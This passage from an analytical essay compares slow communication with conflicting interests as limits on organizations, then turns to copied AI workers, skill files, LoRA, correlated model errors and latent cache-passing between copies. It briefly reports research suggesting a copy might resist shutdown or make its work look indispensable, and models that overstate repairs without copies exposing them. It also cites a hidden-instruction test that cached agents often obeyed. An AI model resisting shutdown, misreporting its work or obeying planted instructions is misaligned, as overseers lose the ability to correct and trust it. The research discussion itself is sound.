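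A firm can also keep both codes and employ a manager who understands them. The salesman explains the extra customer's problem to this manager, who passes it on in the other unit's terms. Hiring a translator makes sense when diagnosis is expensive enough that giving up the specialized codes would be costly, but not so expensive that an additional step eliminates the profit.

When diagnosis becomes easier, a common code can replace the translator, and the units can deal with each other directly. Garicano and Prat use this to explain an observation by Robert Herbold, a former chief operating officer of Microsoft, that standardizing practices and centralizing systems brought benefits people usually associate with decentralization. Easier communication can remove managers who translate between units, but in Garicano's model it gives managers who answer questions more of them to answer, so whether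 a hierarchy grows or shrinks depends on what its managers were doing.

### What a faster channel would remove

In these models, "communication cost" covers three separate things: sending a message, understanding it, and combining several messages into one result or decision.

Radner's 1,000 reports show how much depends on the difference. Suppose that 100 managers need ten minutes to send a result, five minutes to absorb a report or result, and five minutes to combine it with what they already have. The slowest chain of work contains 7 sending steps, 17 absorbing steps and 17 combining steps:

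| Improvement | Sending | Absorbing | Combining | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 85 | 85 | 240 |
| Instant channel | 0 | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| Instant channel and absorption ten times faster | 0 | 8.5 | 85 | 93.5 |

A faster channel removes only the time it takes to send a message. In Garicano's model, an employee's question might take half an hour of the manager's time, including six minutes to walk to the employee's desk. If workers still pass up 10% of their problems, replacing the walk with a video call lets the manager support 25 workers instead of 20. To support 200, the manager would also have to understand each question and work out the answer in three minutes.

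In Dessein and Santos's model, a faster channel helps when messages arrive too late or not at all. It does little when the right person receives a message but misunderstands it. Two units with different codes have this second problem, since a customer's description can arrive immediately and still make no sense to an engineer in the other unit. A common code would make such messages easier to understand, but each unit would lose some precision in its own work.

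Combining information is often harder than Radner's model implies. To add up the cost of 40 proposed repairs, a firm needs 39 additions, which it can divide among as many people as it likes. But if any repair might interfere with any other, the firm has 780 pairs to check. Assistants can check the pairs separately, but someone still has to choose a set of repairs that works as a whole. The economist Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1934 that coordination means weighing each decision against all the others, so it must "pass through a single brain". A central AI that received every report instantly would still have to do this weighing.

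## Whether slow communication or conflicting interests limits organizations more

In the economic models so far, everyone in the firm wants the same thing, but real employees can gain by withholding or slanting what they know. A sales agent whose forecast will determine their quota has a reason to forecast low. The engineer who repaired the payment service may sound surer of the repair than the tests justify. If employees do this, a faster channel will mostly deliver the same incomplete or slanted reports sooner.

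Economists have usually studied slow communication and conflicting interests separately, as Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2020) note in *Face-to-Face Communication in Organisations*. Some models deal with conflicting incentives. Others, including those of Radner, Garicano, and Bolton and Dewatripont, leave incentives out and treat the time that communication takes as the obstacle.

### How much a biased employee can say

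Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information people communicate when their interests differ. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver needs for a decision. Sending a message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and the receiver cannot check the message, so economists call it cheap talk. The sender cannot commit to telling the truth, and the receiver cannot commit to a particular response.

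Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) suggest a regional manager and a chief executive as an example. Suppose the right investment in the region is between zero and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The chief executive wants to invest the right amount. The manager knows what that amount is but always wants to invest $5 million more. With $100 million scaled to 1, this bias, b, is 1/20. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the actual investment and the one they want.

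The manager cannot convey an exact figure. If the chief executive believed whatever the manager reported, the manager would add $5 million. The chief executive would expect this and subtract $5 million, so the manager would add $10 million, and so on.

Vaguer messages can keep the manager honest. Suppose the manager can only call the region's needs small, medium or large, and the chief executive invests the average of the amounts each word covers. To exaggerate, the manager has to move up a whole category, which usually brings in far more than the extra $5 million the manager wants. The manager will therefore be honest if the boundaries between categories are in the right places.

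Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, and Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, show how to find those places. At a boundary, the manager must be indifferent between the two neighbouring words, so the investment the manager wants must lie halfway between the two that the chief executive would make. If mᵢ is a boundary, and mᵢ₋₁ and mᵢ₊₁ are the ones on either side, this condition simplifies to

mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ = (mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

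Each category must therefore be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or $20 million here. With three categories, the widths in millions of dollars are w, w + 20 and w + 40. They must add up to 100, so w is about 13.3 and the boundaries are at $13.3 million and $46.7 million. The chief executive invests the midpoint of the reported category, which is $6.7 million, $30 million or $73.3 million. Four categories are impossible because their widths would add up to more than $120 million.

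The manager uses the three words with probabilities of 2/15, 1/3 and 8/15, so the average message carries about 1.4 bits. At the 39 bits per second that Coupé and colleagues measured for speech, conveying that much information takes less than a twentieth of a second. The chief executive would learn no more about the right amount from a thousand pages of the manager's arguments without being able to check some of them.

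The maximum number of usable categories depends only on the bias, and is the largest N for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. If the manager wanted only $1 million too much, there could be at most seven categories, carrying about 2.6 bits. With a bias of $25 million or more, the manager could convey nothing. Communication can also fail at any smaller bias, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the chief executive ignores the manager and the manager has no reason to say anything meaningful.

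This hurts both of them. The chief executive's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is $12.6 million, although the two disagree by only $5 million. If the chief executive let the manager decide, the error would always be $5 million. So delegating the decision can be better than asking for advice, even when the adviser is biased.

### The same firm with shared goals

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner took the opposite starting point in their theory of teams, published in 1972. As Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2008) explain in *Mechanism Design with Limited Communication*, all the members of a team in this theory share the same goals and only communication is limited. A manager who shared the chief executive's goal would divide the range into equal categories, as many as the channel allowed. The table compares this manager with the biased one, assuming that the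 biased manager conveys as much as possible:

| Different messages the channel allows | Typical error with shared goals | Typical error if the manager wants $5 million more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | $28.9 million | $28.9 million |
| 2 | $14.4 million | $15.3 million |
| 3 | $9.6 million | $12.6 million |
| 10 | $2.9 million | $12.6 million |
| 1,000 | $0.03 million | $12.6 million |

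With only two messages, the conflict of interest hardly matters, because the channel is too crude for either manager to say much. With a thousand, almost all of the remaining error comes from the conflict. The greater obstacle therefore depends on how good communication already is, and conflicting interests matter relatively more as it improves.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari combine the two obstacles in one model. An owner buys from two producers, each of whom knows their own cost, and there is time for only a limited number of messages before production starts. The owner has to pay producers enough that those with low costs do not claim to have high ones. The best plan therefore treats a cost of c as if it were

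c + F(c)/f(c),

where F(c) is the probability that a producer's cost is c or lower, and f(c) is the probability density at c. If costs are equally likely to be anywhere from $10 to $20, the owner plans as if a producer with a cost of $15 had a cost of $20. Better communication helps the owner fit production to these inflated costs, but they stay inflated. Mookherjee and Tsumagari conclude that the owner should write all the contracts but let the producers decide how much to make, since the producers still know more about their costs than they have had time to report.

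### What makes conflict more or less harmful

A chief executive who could check the manager's claims would learn more. If the manager had to send sales records that nobody could fake, more bandwidth might help, because the records contain more data than a claim about them. Somebody would still have to read the records, so the time it takes to absorb them would again be a limit.

Comparisons can also be more credible than absolute claims. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who wants at most one. The seller only wants to make a sale, so they would exaggerate the value of both goods but have no reason to lie about which is better. If the seller names the better one, the probability of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a manager who exaggerates the value of every project might still rank them honestly.

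*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that laboratory participants passed on less information when their interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but consistently more than the model allows. The 1.4 bits are therefore a limit for a purely self-interested manager, and many real managers would probably convey somewhat more.

Conflicting interests can also do harm even when nobody distorts a report. In Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), a biased sender who must spend resources to learn passes on everything she knows, but chooses to learn less. A better channel would not supply the information she never gathered, and it can even be a disadvantage. According to *Noisy talk*, adding a small amount of random error to the channel can make communication more useful for almost every level of bias.

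*Communication and Influence* (Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat, 2011) assumes that nobody lies and still finds that people communicate too little. Speaking and listening both take effort, and people ignore most of the benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make. They neglect speaking more than listening, because a listener can use the information directly, while a speaker benefits only if the listener pays attention and acts on it. When some members of an organization start to depend more on one another, they become less interested in talking to the other members, who become more interested in what they are doing.

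### Police control rooms in Manchester

Battiston and colleagues studied this kind of effort in the Greater Manchester Police, where a handler answers each emergency call and types a description of the incident, and a radio operator reads it and sends an officer. Between November 2009 and January 2012, these employees worked in four rooms in different parts of the city. A computer gave each call to the next free handler, so it was largely chance whether the handler sat in the same room as the operator responsible for the area of the incident.

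Handlers and operators could always exchange electronic messages, and those in the same room could also talk face to face. Talking could save time because some written descriptions were unclear and others were too long. An operator could often get the few important facts faster by asking the handler than by searching the text.

Officers arrived 2% sooner on average when the call handler and operator shared a room. *Face-to-Face Communication in Organizations*, the three economists' Microeconomic Insights summary of their own research, reports an improvement of about 10% for very urgent incidents and roughly none for routine ones. Handlers who shared a room with the operator took 2.5% longer to become available for another call. Sitting on opposite sides of the same room was equivalent to working in different parts of Manchester.

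In 2012 the police moved all the handlers to one site and the operators to two others. For pairs who had previously shared a room, response times to violent crimes were then about 8% longer than the year before, an increase of around one minute for a typical incident.

The benefit also depended on the handler's interests. Supervisors judged handlers partly by how quickly they became available for new calls, and handlers were not responsible for how soon an officer arrived. In the month of a handler's performance review, sharing a room did not speed up the response. Handlers helped more just after a pay upgrade, when they had less to gain from looking quick. They also helped more if the operator was the same gender, close in age, or someone they had often worked with.

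Battiston and colleagues explain this with a model in which the handler can work more slowly to help the operator work faster. The operator gains π units of speed for each unit the handler gives up, and ω is the weight the handler gives to the operator's delays relative to the handler's own. If both have the same amount of spare capacity, the handler helps only when ω × π is greater than 1. If π is 2, the handler has to care more than half as much about the operator's delays as about their own. If better technology raises π to 4, that threshold falls to a quarter. A handler who does not care about the operator's delays at all will not help, however good the technology is.

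### Factories with better networks

A faster channel can also change who makes decisions. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) tests Garicano's prediction that easier communication moves decisions up the hierarchy and easier access to information moves them down. It compares ambassadors, who lost most of their decision-making power once they could easily consult their governments, with nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor.

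They surveyed manufacturing plants in the United States and, according to an earlier version of the paper, seven European countries. They asked whether plant managers could decide on investment, hiring, new products and marketing, and whether production workers could choose their tasks and pace. They then matched the answers to data on each firm's software.

Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning software, which combines a company's data on orders, stocks, staff and finances in one system. Production workers had more autonomy where they used computers for design and manufacturing. Both technologies were also associated with more employees per plant manager. Intranets (internal company networks) were associated with less autonomy for both workers and managers, and had no clear effect on the number of employees per manager.

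Firms that already wanted to centralize might have been more likely to install an intranet. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used differences in telecommunications prices caused by national regulation. For the planning software, they used a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier started. Both methods strengthened the results.

These results support the view that communication costs shape firms, but they are weak evidence of how much those costs limit performance, because the study measures who makes decisions and not how good the decisions are. A headquarters that distrusted its plant managers might also use an intranet to take decisions away from them. Bloom and colleagues accept that incentives may matter, but they consider information costs a major influence in their own right and report further tests that support this.

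In some jobs, neither obstacle matters much. Microeconomic Insights cites a 2015 experiment in which a Chinese call centre chose employees at random to work from home. Their performance and job satisfaction improved. Each employee handled calls alone, so they lost little by being away from their colleagues.

### The dispute over superintelligent organizations

People who discuss superintelligence online have long disagreed about why large organizations are not already superintelligent. Some blame bandwidth, and compare an organization to a brain whose parts can barely communicate. Others reply that much of a modern company's information never passes through speech. A pharmacy chain, for example, can record what millions of customers buy and use the data to set prices and stock shelves. Defenders of the bandwidth explanation answer that such a system is only as good as its algorithms, and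 that everything outside it still has to wait for people.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argues that the scarce things are noticing which discoveries matter, spreading them, and giving money and research topics to the right people. The commenter estimates from four lists of significant advances in science and technology that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of journals grew by about the same factor over that period. Researchers can read only so many papers, and they tend to read those that others have already cited. The commenter claims that a model of this copying explains nearly all of the differences in citations, leaving little to be explained by the papers' quality.

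Several people replied that scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The early experiments were simple and many laboratories could do them, but a few years later a publishable one might involve stacking several perfectly clean layers, placing wires at exact points on them and destroying the material underneath. The organizational explanation also seems to imply that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and still progress as fast as it does now, and this commenter doubted that it could.

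The lists cannot show what caused the decline. As another participant pointed out, it could reflect poor organization, harder problems, or a failure to recognize recent work. Lists of significant advances also tend to include only the few most important discoveries of each period, so the number per scientist would fall as the number of scientists grew, even if none of these explanations were true.

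The argument about recognition is still a good objection to the idea that faster transmission would be enough. Somebody has to read and judge a paper before anyone can build on it, so faster transmission would only lengthen the queue of unread papers. But the limit here is how quickly people can absorb research, which fits a broader version of the bandwidth explanation. Researchers' choice of projects also depends partly on their career interests. According to one reply, doctoral students need a result within a few years, and those who attempt something big and fail do not get funding later. Many therefore combine an ambitious project with several safer ones.

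### Which kinds of work each explanation fits

The evidence that slow communication is the main limit is strongest for urgent work in which one person depends on another's complicated information. The Manchester study is especially useful because both the communication channel and the incentives varied within one organization. Being able to talk made the most difference in the most urgent cases, but only when handlers had no pressing reason to look after their own results. Repairing a payment service during an outage is probably similar, if everyone involved mainly wants it working again.

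Conflicting interests are likely to matter more when a report determines the sender's budget, targets or reputation, as with investment requests and sales forecasts. Support for this comes mainly from theory and laboratory experiments, so we know more about the direction of the effect than its size in real firms. In research, the time it takes to read and judge new work seems more likely to limit progress than the time it takes to send it, although the increasing difficulty of the problems may matter as much.

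Slow communication and conflicting interests can both limit what a single document conveys. The engineer has no obvious reason to mislead the chief executive about which log files are unreliable, and left this out because there was no room on the page. The chief executive would learn it from a longer report, given time to read it. But the engineer has a reason to overstate confidence in the repair, because it affects how others judge the engineer's work. A longer report could repeat the same overconfident claim, and the chief executive would learn more only by having someone check the test results.

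## Copying trained AI workers

Patel expects copying to remove both obstacles. A copied worker needs no teaching because it starts with everything the original learned in training. He adds in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a firm staffed by copies would have no principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the trouble caused when employees pursue their own aims instead of their employer's, like the regional manager who always wanted $5 million more.

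### What a copy contains

A model's weights are a file of numbers, which a computer can copy exactly. Given the same input, the copy behaves as the original would, except that models usually pick each token partly at random.

The context is separate from the weights, so a copy of the weights alone contains nothing from the first worker's month on the payment fault. If the company also copies the log files, test results and notes, the new worker can continue where the first one stopped. The two are then interchangeable, but they begin to differ as soon as they read different things. If the first worker's software had already condensed its context, the copy gets only the condensed version.

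### One training bill for many workers

A company that needs 1,000 people who understand its payment system has to teach each of them. If that costs $100,000 per person in wages and teachers' time, the total is $100 million. If training one AI worker to the same standard costs $5 million, the training cost per worker is $5,000 for 1,000 copies and $500 for 10,000. On training costs alone, the AI is cheaper once the company needs more than 50 workers. Patel concludes that firms could afford to train AI workers far more deeply than people, for example to doctoral level in every relevant field.

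Increasing returns occur when doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output. *Train once, deploy many*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, describes copying as a source of increasing returns that human workers cannot provide. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model and also spend more on training that model, whereas twice as many people need twice as much teaching.

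Each copy still needs chips to run on. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that this number falls if each copy uses more computing power while it works. If each uses 100 times as much, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. But total computing capacity is growing quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

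A thousand copies of a trained AI worker can answer a thousand customers at once, but they all start with the same knowledge.

### Handing over a skill learned later

When one copy learns something useful on the job, the company will want the others to have it too. The simplest way to share it is to write it down. Anthropic developed a format for this called a skill, a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts or templates. Anthropic compares creating a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. According to Agent Skills, the format's website, an agent starts with only the name and description of each skill. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to need them, so it can have many skills available without filling its context.

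To measure how much these files help, Li, Liu and colleagues tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had prepared (*SkillsBench*, 2026). The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 percentage points, and smaller in software engineering, at 11.6 points, probably because models already learn a lot about software in training. Short, focused skills worked better than exhaustive ones.

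In three of the combinations, the agent also had to write its own skills before starting each task. These agents scored 8 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the files it had written, and sometimes the instructions were wrong but worded confidently. This is a harsh test of AI-written instructions, because the agents wrote them before they had any experience of the task. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that starts from a generic file and improves it repeatedly. On the same benchmark, this method reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for skills written by people and 45.5% for no skills.

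A skill file leaves out whatever its writer does not notice or cannot put into words, and every copy of the model has to read it again for each new task. The company can instead train the model further and distribute the change in its weights, which passes on the skill without instructions.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps that change small. As Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) explain in *LoRA*, the weights in one part of a model form a matrix W with d rows and k columns. Training leaves W as it is and learns two much thinner matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, can be as low as 1. The model then replaces W with

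W + BA.

The product BA has an entry for every weight in W, so every weight can change, but they cannot all change independently. In GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, such a matrix can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million weights. With a rank of 4, B and A contain a total of 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 numbers, about 1/1,500 as many. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, which reduced the file for each new skill from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A company could store GPT-3 and 100 such add-ons in 354 gigabytes, while 100 complete models would take up 35,000 gigabytes.

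*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports when such a small add-on is enough. LoRA matched full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, on small and medium-sized sets of examples, but fell behind when the training data exceeded what the add-on could hold. It also matched full fine-tuning when the model learned by trial and error, even at rank 1. On a model with 8 billion weights, a rank-1 add-on has about 3 million numbers. Each attempt at a math problem provides roughly one bit of information, whether the answer was right, so 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems provide only about 320,000 bits.

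Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change a model's weights in structurally very different ways, so two models that score equally well on the trained task might still behave differently on other tasks.

Copying a fully fine-tuned model preserves everything in its weights, but the company has to store a complete model for every skill. Full fine-tuning also usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, according to Thinking Machines. With either kind of training, the copy doesn't get anything from the first worker's context that wasn't turned into a training example. A trained skill also works only with the model it was trained on, whereas another company's model can read a skill file. Combining several separately trained skills in one model is another problem.

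In 2026 written skills are spreading while one large supplier, OpenAI, is withdrawing fine-tuning. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) listed adopters of the format including GitHub, VS Code and Cursor, which many programmers use, and noted that OpenAI added skills to its coding agent's documentation in December 2025. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million skills. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of services it is retiring, organizations that had never fine-tuned its models have been unable to start since May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to create new fine-tuned models from January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Companies that run models on their own machines can still use add-ons, and common software can serve many add-ons at once from a single server.

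### What copies have to tell one another

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so a word in the same context has the same meaning for both. A short phrase should therefore call up the same associations in both, as far as these depend on training. Colleagues need years to build up such a shared vocabulary.

Copies have the same training, so one can learn from another's message only what differs between their contexts. A copy that has never seen the March files will understand "It's the March fault again" no better than a new employee would. People can have the same trouble understanding notes they wrote to themselves a year ago.

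The results of long work count as a difference in context. If one copy spends ten hours finding the cause of a fault, another with the same log files could probably find it too, but a one-sentence message would save it most of that time. Copies therefore have plenty to exchange when they divide up a job, but very little when they have all done the same work on the same material.

### Whether copies share goals

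A copy has no salary, career or family, so it lacks some of the reasons employees have to slant their reports. But a copy's aims also depend on its instructions. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that Anthropic set up in December 2025, in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. In one version, every agent was a copy of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, with instructions based on an interview with the person it represented. The copies made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One copy selling an old folding bicycle asked for $75, another offered $55, and they settled on $65.

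These copies were loyal to their owners and bargained as instructed, but the bargaining shows that copies with identical weights can still have conflicting interests. If a company gives one copy a sales target and another a budget to protect, it may recreate the disputes between its old sales and finance departments. Even if it gives every copy the same overall goal, copies with different information might disagree about how to achieve it.

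Researchers have also had copies play simple games against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models always cooperated with their own copies, while a model with 8 billion weights mostly defected against its own. When this model played a larger one, both ended up defecting. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), most of the 16 models tested cooperated with their own copies at least as much as with other models. Being copies seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation if the model is inclined to defect.

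Telling a model that it is playing against itself has an inconsistent effect. The 2025 study *The AI in the Mirror* used a game in which players contribute points to a common pool and each is tempted to let the others contribute instead. In the first experiment, telling models they were playing themselves changed their contributions by at most 4 points. With one exception, models instructed to serve the group contributed less when told this, and models instructed to be selfish contributed more.

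A model's behavior may also depend on what it regards as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that models try to preserve whatever they identify with. A copy that identified with its own context might have a reason to resist being shut down, or to make its work look indispensable, while one that identified with its weights would lose little as long as other copies kept running.

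Copies that agreed with one another on everything could still have aims their owners do not share. If training has left a model inclined to overstate how well its repairs work, every copy will do the same, and none will have a reason to expose it. Patel's claim is about employees who put their own aims ahead of the firm's profits, but copying does not correct an aim that was wrong in the original. Patel partly accepts this, since he expects the principal-agent problem to get worse between AI executives, who would know everything about the firm, and shareholders, who would know no more than they do now.

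### Shared mistakes

A second opinion is useful if the second person might be right where the first was wrong. Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models answering questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. For two closely related models from Meta, the figure was 97%. In a larger collection of 349 models, pairs from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on their mistakes. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

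Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell exactly together. Among human forecasters the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasts have errors of similar size and every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

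n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and a million would be worth only 1.3. At 0.2, a large crowd of people is worth 5.

Copies of a single model should have even more in common, since only their contexts and the element of chance in their answers can set them apart. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. On 15 of the others it learned something false in training, so every copy gives the same wrong answer. The remaining 5 mistakes are random slips, which could fall on any of the other 85 questions. The table compares a majority vote among such copies with a vote among workers who are just as accurate but make their mistakes independently:

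| Number voting | Correct answers, independent mistakes | Correct answers, copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 84.8 |
| 15 | 99.6 | 85.0 |

Voting among the copies removes the slips, and five copies are enough to remove nearly all of them. But no number of copies can get more than 85 answers right.

In practice, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

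Having one copy check another's work has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepts mistakes it would have made too. Pang found that a fresh context helps agents catch some errors when they review code. But a reviewer with the same weights is unlikely to catch a false belief that comes from training.

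A company could use several different models instead. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou measured the similarity of 38 models by compressing their answers together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. They report that the least similar pairs shared about half as many wrong answers beyond chance as the most similar pairs did. Mixing models therefore makes workers better at checking each other's answers, but they would no longer attach exactly the same meanings to their words, and the company could not simply copy a skill trained into one model's weights to the others.

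## Passing internal states instead of text

A copy that reports its work in writing leaves things out, as the engineer did. Patel suggests in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that copies could skip the report and send each other their internal states, which he calls "lossless latent representations". Several research groups have built small teams of AI agents that do this.

### How one copy continues from another's cache

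Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a system called LatentMAS, in which all the agents are copies of one model with different instructions. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn, and only the solver writes any text. Copy A passes its work to copy B as follows:

1. A reads the question and its instructions and builds up its KV cache.
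2. A then thinks without writing. A model normally uses its last hidden state to choose a word, and reads that word back in as its next input. LatentMAS leaves out the word and feeds the hidden state back in. Each repetition adds another set of keys and values to the cache.
3. The software copies A's cache and places it in front of B's own, layer by layer.
4. B continues as if it had already read and thought everything in A's cache.

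The second step needs a conversion because the last layer's outputs follow different patterns from the first layer's usual inputs. LatentMAS multiplies each hidden state by a fixed matrix, calculated once from the model's tables of input and output words. This conversion raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tests. Accuracy was highest with roughly 40 to 80 silent steps.

B uses A's cache in the same way as its own. If q is the query, the list of numbers that B compares with the stored keys, the value stored for token j gets the weight

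wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d),

where kⱼ is the key for token j and d is the length of a key. Because the weighted sum of the values includes A's tokens as well as B's, B can draw on anything A read, and A never has to decide what B will need.

In many models the keys also encode each token's position, and each agent numbers its tokens from 1. *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) therefore renumbers the sender's tokens so that the two caches form one continuous sequence.

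### Other kinds of internal state

Liu compares eighteen methods, which differ mainly in what they send. CIPHER sends averaged embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word at the model's input. Suppose A assigns a probability of 60% to "timeout" as the next word and 40% to "duplicate". In text, A can send only one of them. CIPHER adds 0.6 times the embedding of "timeout" to 0.4 times the embedding of "duplicate" and sends the result, so B receives information about A's uncertainty but little about the evidence behind it.

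Interlat, the method in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, sends a series of hidden states from the last layer and uses an extra trained component to help the receiver read them. Cache-to-Cache (C2C) connects two different models by training a separate network to translate the sender's KV cache into numbers the receiver can use. KVComm sends the KV cache for only some of the layers.

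All of these methods need access to the internals of both models, so researchers mostly test them on small models with public weights. A company that rents a closed model could use them only if the supplier supported them. The messages are also lists of numbers that people cannot read.

### How much larger the cache is

Many of these experiments use Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 8 billion weights and 36 layers. For each token, every layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each, and each number takes up 16 bits. The cache for one token is therefore

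2 × 36 × 1,024 × 16 = 1,179,648 bits.

*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure for this model, 144 kibibytes. The token itself carries at most about 17 bits, so the cache is about 70,000 times larger.

Suppose A's log files, test results and notes come to 30,000 tokens. They take up about 64 kilobytes as text and about 4.4 gigabytes as a cache. Over a Wi-Fi connection of 300 million bits per second, the text would arrive in about two milliseconds and the cache in about two minutes. Chips in the same machine can exchange 450 gigabytes per second, so sending the cache between them would take about a hundredth of a second.

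Sending the cache can therefore be slower than sending text, even though it leaves the receiver with less work. Dai, Xiang and Yang (2026), in *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, modelled robots and drones that cooperate over a wireless network. In their simulations, which method was faster depended on the connection speed and the agents' computing power.

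### What an identical copy can rebuild

An identical copy of A that receives A's 30,000 tokens can compute the same cache, apart from small rounding differences. The tokens contain at most about 510,000 bits of information, and computing the cache from them cannot add any. B therefore does not learn 70,000 times as much from the cache as from the text, even though the cache takes 35 billion bits to store.

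Zou and colleagues prove that an agent that receives the cache produces the same outputs as one that receives the earlier agent's outputs directly as input. They present the theorem as proof that the cache loses nothing, but it also means that an agent gets nothing from the cache that it would not get from the complete input. Jin and colleagues assume that, for identical models, a cache and the token sequence behind it are roughly equivalent.

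B could also reproduce the hidden states from A's silent thinking by repeating the same steps, because those steps involve no random choices. If A had written its thoughts as text, picking words partly at random, B would need those words too, because it might pick different ones.

Passing the cache mainly saves work. B does not have to process the transcript again, although this is fairly quick because a model can read many tokens in parallel. A does not have to write a summary, which usually saves more time because a model writes one token after another. When Rossi and colleagues gave three copies of Qwen3-8B long articles to read and report on, the copies typically took 73 seconds to produce their reports. The cache also contains everything that a summary would leave out.

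LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the same teams communicating in text, and its agents wrote 71% to 84% fewer tokens. Zou and colleagues also report that accuracy was higher by 2.8% on average for the chain of four agents and by 4.6% when three specialists reported to a summarizer.

Other groups have not found the same advantage in accuracy. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared text teams with LatentMAS in 21 combinations of model and test. The text teams did better in 18, LatentMAS in one, and two were ties. For Qwen3-8B on the same 30 competition problems in mathematics, Zou and colleagues report 16 correct answers for the text team and 17 for LatentMAS, while Zhang, Li and colleagues report 23 and 14. A third group (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference in *LatCom*,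 where text teams averaged 75.6% over seven tests and LatentMAS averaged 75.9% on a smaller Qwen3 model. The gain in speed is therefore much better established than any gain in accuracy.

Two results from Jin and colleagues seem to conflict with the rebuild argument. In one test, they hid an extra instruction halfway through a long document. Agents followed the instruction 16% of the time when they received the document as text and 73% of the time when they received it as a cache. In the other test, the researchers mixed 25 sentences from unrelated problems into a worked solution. Agents then solved 40% of the problems when given the text and 77% when given the cache. Under the researchers' own assumption, the two versions should have been roughly equivalent. The cache could not have contained extra information about the material, so the difference may come from how each version arranged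 it.

The argument applies only to identical copies. If a company has fine-tuned A and B for different jobs, the same text produces a different cache in each. A's cache could then contain something that B could not have computed, but B might not be able to use it. Zhang and colleagues describe DroidSpeak, a method for fine-tuned variants of one model in which the receiver reuses the sender's cache for some layers and recomputes the others. Variants can therefore use part of each other's internal state, but this is still less than Patel's comparison with the layers of a single network implies.

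### Swapping in the wrong cache

A team might score better after exchanging caches even if the receiver doesn't use the information in them, because any extra numbers could change how the receiver works. Two research groups tested this by giving the receiver a cache from a different question.

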